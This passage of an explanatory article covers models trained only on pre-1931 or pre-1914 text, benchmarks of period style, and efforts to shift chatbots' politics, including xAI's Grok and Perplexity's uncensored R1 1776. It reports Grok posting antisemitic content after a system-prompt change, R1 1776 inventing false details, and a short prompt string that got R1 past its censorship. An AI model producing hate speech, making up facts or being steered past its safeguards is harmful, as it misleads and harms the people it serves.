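*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presented a much larger model of the past. Talkie has 13 billion weights, and its corpus contains 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is 1931 because works from 1930 had just entered the public domain in the United States. Since training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, talkie needed about 165 times as much as GPT-1914. At the same efficiency, that would cost about $240,000, though large runs usually use their processors more efficiently.

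The team also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of compute. Any large difference between the two models should therefore come from the corpus, so comparing them is an unusually clean test of what retraining on different text achieves.

Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Leaving out questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. The team also tested talkie on programming, giving it a few example Python functions in the prompt and 100 attempts per problem. It solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

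Some of the apparent loss of ability comes from the wording of the tests. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Language Model from 1913* using HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing scenes that depended on modern life changed the scores very little. They then had Claude rewrite some of the remaining scenes in 1800s prose, so that baking cookies might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The comparison included their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a corpus that ends in 1913.

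| Model | Original test | Rewritten test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern, from 2019) | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 40.0% |

The gap between talkie and Qwen3-4B shrank from 16 points to less than 2. TypewriterLM also improved but remained weak, since guessing would score 25%.

Transcription errors are another cause. Text from 1930 exists mainly on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes, especially with complicated layouts. Levine and colleagues trained models on human and machine transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of compute, models trained on the machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on the human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI systems read scans more accurately, but the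 team found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old documents, so it is building its own text-recognition system for historical material.

### Later facts in an old corpus

Temporal leakage is the presence of information from after a model's cutoff date. It can come from a modern book with the wrong date in a library catalogue, or from a recent introduction or footnote in a new edition of an old book. The talkie team used a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases. Even so, an earlier version with seven billion weights could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president and name laws from the New Deal. The 13-billion-weight model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

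Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to the dates in library records. For a journal or other series, the recorded date may be the year when publication began, so a volume printed in the 1960s can pass a filter for text from before 1914. This was how the model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Searching the text for later dates is also unreliable. Kocur found that scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in a Polish encyclopedia, and that a genuine document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan was due to run until then. Some modern books also contain no obviously modern words. Kocur found 13 scans from a collection that lends modern editions, and checking the recorded dates would have caught none of them. A stricter rule removes more good text along with the bad, as with filters for dangerous biology.

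To estimate how much had leaked, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The table uses their more lenient standard, which required an answer to add correct information about the event but not to give the right year.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after post-training | 53.3% | 0.9% |
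| TypewriterLM, base model | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after post-training on the larger dataset | 20.3% | 0.6% |

For the post-trained talkie, 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. None of those answers also gave the correct year, so some may have been good guesses from the wording of the question. The low rates are only moderately reassuring, because both models also failed to recall many events that their training data could legitimately have covered. They may therefore also contain later facts that the questions did not bring out. Most of talkie's knowledge showed up only after post-training, and an audit of the base model alone would have missed it. Luo and colleagues add that later social values could leak in too, and nobody has a good test for those.

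### Modern habits from a modern judge

Post-training can introduce modern knowledge and behavior even when the pre-training corpus contains no modern text. There are no chatbot transcripts from 1930, and a model fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data would learn modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant behaves. Levine and colleagues therefore made their first fine-tuning examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

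This did not make talkie good at following instructions, so the team continued with preference training and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. A final round of fine-tuning used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After training with Claude's feedback, the earlier seven-billion-weight version wrote in listicles, the list-shaped articles common on the web. Old manuals contain lists too, so the judge presumably only had to reward a format the model already produced now and then. The team hopes its own historical models will eventually be good enough to judge the answers.

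Luo and colleagues restricted the vocabulary of their fine-tuning data instead of using a modern judge of style. Each answer could use only words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". They made one set of 1,000 examples, modeled on LIMA, and another of about 288,000. Claude wrote the questions for the smaller set, but the answers came from the old texts.

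They then compared TypewriterLM's answers with those of GPT-1900, a historical model less than half its size that had been fine-tuned on answers written freely by modern models. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred TypewriterLM's answers 46.5% of the time after training on the small set and 42% after training on the large one. The restriction probably made the model somewhat less helpful. A modern judge may also prefer modern answers, which the restriction was meant to prevent.

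### Scoring the probability of real answers

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison of the three approaches with *Chronologic*, a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies what kind of person is writing and when. One is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The real text credits Indians themselves, while one of the wrong answers, from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Learning only a general old-fashioned style would not help a model choose between them.

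The benchmark scores models in two ways. The first measures the average probability per token that a model gives to the real answer and to several wrong ones, some historical and others written by modern models. The model gets the question right if the real answer is the most probable. The Brier score in the table measures the error in the probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference | Brier score |
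|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% | 0.1574 |
| talkie, after post-training | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 0.1593 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% | 0.1628 |

Each question had between three and seven wrong answers, so guessing would score between 12.5% and 25%. The original Qwen scored below that range in the first two categories because it assigned higher probability to the wrong answers in modern wording than to the real ones. Talkie scored higher than its twin in every category, so changing the corpus clearly mattered. Talkie's post-training then lowered its knowledge score by 19 points.

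Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 119 books from 1875 to 1924, about 14.6 million tokens, or one eighteen-thousandth of talkie's corpus. This closed about 89% of the gap to talkie in filling in missing text, but only 35% in writing for a given context, and it slightly lowered the score for knowledge. One explanation is that a general sense of period style is enough to fill many gaps in a text, whereas writing as a particular kind of person requires knowing how that person differed from others at the time. A small sample of books would teach much less about those differences than about period style.

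Qwen and talkie differ in size and design as well as in training, so these percentages are only a rough guide. A better experiment would be to fine-tune talkie's modern twin on old books and compare it directly with talkie, which has the same design but was trained on such text from the start. The benchmark's results do not include a twin fine-tuned this way.

### When the models write freely

In the second method, the models write their own answers. Claude compares each answer with the real one and, for the harder questions, with the wrong ones too. The researchers set the scale for those questions so that real answers average 90. A separate classifier estimates the date of the writing. In the last column, a positive number means the text sounded too modern.

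| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference | Average dating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 | 105 years |
| talkie, after post-training | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 13 years |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79 years |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 28 years |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 3 years |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 7 years |
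| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4 years |

The earlier finding that a prompt cannot produce period style no longer holds for the strongest models. With prompting alone, GPT-4o still sounded 79 years too modern, much as in the 2025 study, but GPT-6 Astra was off by only four years on average. The strongest models also use the context they are given. When the researchers attached the wrong author and date to each question, GPT-5.4's score for writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

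Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 questions and answers based on old books nearly eliminated its dating error and raised its writing score by about ten points, slightly less than the 11-point difference the researchers treat as statistically significant. It also lowered the model's scores by 27 points in filling in missing text and six in knowledge. For someone with access to a newer model, this fine-tuning would have been a poor choice, since GPT-5.6 did better on all three kinds of question without it.

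Talkie wrote better answers than GPT-4o but far worse ones than the newest models. The researchers estimate that each ten-point gap in writing score adds about five percentage points to the chance that a human reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. By that estimate, readers would choose GPT-6 Astra's writing over talkie's about 69% of the time. Excluding text written after a cutoff date also doesn't teach a model to distinguish 1840 from 1920. Talkie tended to sound too modern for the earlier decades, probably because more of its corpus comes from the later ones.

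### Why the two rankings differ

The two tables' rankings differ largely because they compare different models. The researchers could not usefully measure probabilities for closed commercial models, so none of those appear in the first table. The rankings partly agree for models that appear in both, and talkie beats the original Qwen at writing for a given context by either method. They disagree on filling in missing text, where talkie gives the real answer a high probability but does very badly when it has to write one. It apparently struggles to understand what the task requires, an ability that comes from post-training.

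The methods also measure different things, because writing one good answer requires much less than having the right probabilities for everything a person of the period might have said. In a medical textbook of 1888, the explanation for why blood flows through the body was that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model wrote that the "primary driver" was the heart's contraction and relaxation. "Primary driver" was rare before 1960, but a model trained on modern text will tend to give it a higher probability than "real cause". The same model might still avoid the phrase when told to write as a doctor of 1888, especially if it can reason first and reject a draft that sounds wrong. In a separate test, reasoning models shown one of their own poor answers next to the real one picked out the real one between 71% and 84% of the time.

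Which result matters depends on the purpose. A teacher who wants a chatbot for students needs answers that are convincing enough, and a commercial model with a good prompt is now the better choice. A historian might instead want to measure how probable a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book is in different countries and decades. That requires reliable probabilities, and Underwood and colleagues think none of the models they tested is good enough yet.

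Good style also doesn't remove a modern model's hindsight. Asked to answer as an American military engineer of 1861 whether rifled guns would replace the older smooth-bore type, GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which assumes an outcome that was still in doubt. Newer models make subtler mistakes, such as filling nineteenth-century dialogue with "thee" and "thou" or making female characters too pious. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reflect on such mistakes, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present.

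That would not help with experiments that require a model to lack certain knowledge. Levine and colleagues mention a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to test whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A modern model's training data already includes the theory, so its success would not be informative, even with prompting or light fine-tuning. The test requires a model trained on a new corpus, and even a few later documents in that corpus might spoil the result.

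Talkie is too weak for that kind of experiment. The team planned to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but does not appear to have done so by early December. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), from September, still describes the 13-billion-weight version as one of the largest historical models. The team estimates that it can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, and expects this to be enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

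## Changing a chatbot's political slant: Grok and R1 1776

A chatbot's political answers, like a historical model's period style, draw on text from throughout its training corpus. In 2025 two companies tried to change an existing model's political answers. Elon Musk said his AI company, xAI, would rewrite the corpus behind its chatbot Grok and train on the result. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, fine-tuned the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to remove state censorship.

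### The plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025 a user of Musk's social network X asked Grok about political violence, and Grok answered that more of it had come from the right than from the left since 2016. Gold reported in the CNN article *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government data. Musk called the answer "objectively false" and said Grok was "parroting legacy media".

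Within three days Musk announced a remedy. The next version of Grok, which he said he might call 3.5 or 4, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and removing mistakes (Kumar, 2025, *'Too much garbage'*). xAI would then retrain the model on the corrected text (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*). He said there was "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but true.

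Musk says he wants Grok to be as truth-seeking as possible. He argues that existing models picked up errors and bias from the media they were trained on, so a corrected corpus would make Grok more accurate. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told CNN that Musk was trying to build a model that reflects his own beliefs, which would make it worse for anyone who doesn't share them all. Frosst also expected retraining from scratch to be slow and expensive, and to harm the model because xAI would be removing a lot of data and adding a bias.

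### Steering Grok with instructions

A developer can change a chatbot's system prompt in minutes. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and some replies included the claim that it had been instructed to accept this as real. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt and reversed it.

In early July xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt instructing it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted attacks on Jews, praised Hitler and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI deleted most of the offensive posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. xAI also removed the line from the prompt. In an apology a few days later, it blamed a separate software update that had given Grok further instructions for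 about 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. If so, the posts came from the same weights that had produced Grok's usual answers before the update.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) described how the new model sometimes searched online for Musk's position before giving an opinion. Its answers to such questions could therefore change whenever Musk posted something new, without any training at all.

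The New York Times later analysed thousands of Grok's responses and found that they had changed with Musk's interventions, despite his promises of neutrality, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

Other tests measure whether Grok will answer, not which way its answers lean. SpeechMap, a project that tests how readily models comply with requests for political speech, scored one version of Grok 4 Fast at 77.5%. xAI then rewrote the system prompt to reduce refusals and asked for a new test, and the score rose to 94.1%. A second version, which answers without reasoning first, rose from 77.9% to 97.9%.

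Meta's independent Oversight Board also tested Grok 4 Fast and nine other models in *An Export We Don't Want*, asking them for satirical poems and protest flyers about various governments. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that the ten models on average refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries. Grok 4 Fast refused none of either kind. A model could comply with every request in both tests and still lean strongly to one side when answering open questions.

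### Whether xAI carried out the plan

Grok 4 cannot have been the result of the plan Musk described, because it came out less than three weeks after the announcement and was the model that was supposed to do the rewriting.

Neither xAI nor any large news organisation appears to have confirmed that any later Grok release was trained on a rewritten corpus. Grok 5, the version most likely to be trained on one, was still unreleased in early December 2026. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese report whose title asks how strong Grok 5 can be, describes one large planned addition to its training data. Musk said in August that xAI planned to include everything the rocket company SpaceX had produced in 25 years, in the hope of making Grok the world's best AI engineer. This would add engineering knowledge and has no obvious bearing on politics.

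xAI could still have rewritten part of the corpus without announcing it, since developers disclose little about their training data. Tests of the finished chatbot could not easily show whether xAI did so, because the chatbot's answers also depend on the system prompt, post-training and the results of its searches.

Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, is the closest public example of the idea. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found many errors in it but thought it was good at turning up obscure details from around the internet. An encyclopedia is a tiny fraction of a training corpus, and the rest would be much harder for xAI to check.

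### What happens when a model corrects its own corpus

A model that rewrites a document can draw on the original text, what it has already learned, and whatever the developer supplies, such as instructions, search results or a list of approved facts. If the developer supplies only an instruction to delete errors, the model has to determine what counts as an error using what it learned from the uncorrected corpus.

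A simple calculation shows where this leads. Suppose documents on some disputed question give either answer A or answer B, and let a be the share that give A. The model changes B to A in a fraction f of the documents that give B, and A to B in a fraction g of those that give A. The new share is

new a = (1 − g) × a + f × (1 − a)

If 70% of the documents give A at the start, and the model favours A so that f is 60% and g is 5%, the share giving A rises to 84.5% after one round. A second round at the same rates raises it to about 90%, and further rounds bring it closer to f/(f + g), or 92%. If the developer's instructions reverse the two rates, the share falls from 70% to 29.5% after one round and approaches 8% over further rounds. The long-run share depends only on how the model makes its corrections, whatever the starting share. In practice the rates would probably change too, since a model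 retrained on a corpus that mostly gives A is more likely to treat B as a mistake.

Whether A is true matters only through f and g, which can help the method. A model trained on many accounts of an event may correct a wrong date in one of them, and it can redo the arithmetic in a badly edited textbook. For such errors, the model may well be more reliable than the average document.

The question about political violence is harder because Grok itself had given the answer that Musk considered false. Without further guidance, it would probably have left that answer in the documents or even added it to some. To get a different result, xAI would have to supply its own facts or rules, which the new corpus would then reflect. Musk would call this removing errors and Frosst would call it adding a bias, but the procedure is the same. The "divisive facts" were one possible source of guidance, but Musk's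 announcement did not explain how xAI would check them.

The earlier experiments with false documents suggest that training on such a corpus could change a model's answers, as long as the documents agree with one another. The model rewriting the corpus would therefore have to make the same correction in millions of documents, including those that only imply the old answer. It might also make changes nobody asked for, as when AI transcription systems added modern facts to the old documents collected for talkie.

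Rewriting the corpus would itself take a lot of computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, while reading or writing a token takes about two. A model that reads a corpus and writes a new version of the same length therefore uses about four operations per weight for each token, or two thirds of the computation needed to train a model of its own size on the result. If it also writes three tokens of reasoning for every token of new text, the total is about ten, which is more than training takes. A smaller model would need less computation but would probably make more mistakes.

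### Fine-tuning away censorship

In February 2025, Perplexity chose the cheaper option of fine-tuning an existing model. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, a month earlier. R1 often refused to answer questions about subjects that China censors, or repeated the Chinese government's position. Perplexity named its fine-tuned version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

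According to Perplexity's account of the dataset, quoted in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, experts listed about 300 censored topics and the company trained a multilingual classifier to recognise them. Perplexity used it to find 40,000 prompts in several languages among questions from users who had agreed to this use. The company then paired the prompts with factual answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, but did not disclose where the answers came from.

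Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 further examples in several languages, using people and language models as judges. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, calls the result "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that the model did as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the part about refusals, at least in English. The researchers collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but other companies' models treated as harmless. R1 1776 gave no refusals or stock answers to any of them.

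Its accuracy was less impressive. Naseh and colleagues found that adding a short string to the prompt made the original R1 start reasoning, which got past the censorship about 98% of the time. They compared these answers with R1 1776's on 600 of the prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1 more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests of 1989, which GPT-4.1 identified as false. The judges were language models and may have made mistakes, but the original R1 evidently still had much of the suppressed information. Fine-tuning on new answers may have taught R1 1776 to make up details as well as to answer freely. Earlier experiments on teaching models new facts found the same risk.

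### What remained in Chinese

China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) tested the free version of R1 1776 in March. In English, the model handled most disputed subjects with more nuance than R1. Its Chinese answers were largely unchanged, and still described Taiwan as part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record on human rights in Xinjiang.

A developer known as xlr8harder had similar results with 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government. TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many of them when asked in Chinese. Xlr8harder suspected that the fine-tuning had failed to generalise because so much Chinese text on politics is censored. But the developer warned that a language model had translated the requests and nobody had checked the translations.

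A technical fault complicates these findings. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, at full precision and after quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. The eight-bit quantised version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision version answered. Perplexity had been serving a quantised version to customers and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, after the March tests.

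Rounding may have erased some of the fine-tuning's changes. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart and fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, both values round to 0.50 and the change disappears. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. Quantisation probably doesn't explain the whole language gap, because it brought back refusals in both English and Chinese, whereas the March tests found problems mainly in Chinese.

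### Corpus or post-training?

DeepSeek's own later models show that post-training can produce a language gap by itself. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports how often three of them gave complete answers to 50 sensitive questions in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 did so 52% of the time in December 2024, R1 30% in January 2025, and an updated R1 2% in May. DeepSeek built both versions of R1 on V3, so the pre-training corpus cannot explain the decline. In English, the updated R1 was slightly more open than the first.

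This may be why Perplexity's changes carried over so poorly to Chinese, even though false facts taught in English had spread easily to other languages. DeepSeek had apparently trained R1 specifically to be evasive in Chinese, and it is unclear how many of Perplexity's 40,000 prompts were in Chinese. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship can be changed but not cleanly removed, and notes that other groups have reduced it by editing the weights.

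The training corpus also affects a model's political slant. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in an open training corpus and tested its effect on a model. Osmonbekov reports that they chose Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, because it had been trained on almost no such text. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted news items, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 items it called China a democracy.

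Waight and colleagues could not repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, where 50% would mean no difference. No one has shown that the American companies intended this. State media in the training corpus is a plausible cause, but the companies' post-training may also work less well in Chinese, and the comparison cannot separate the two.
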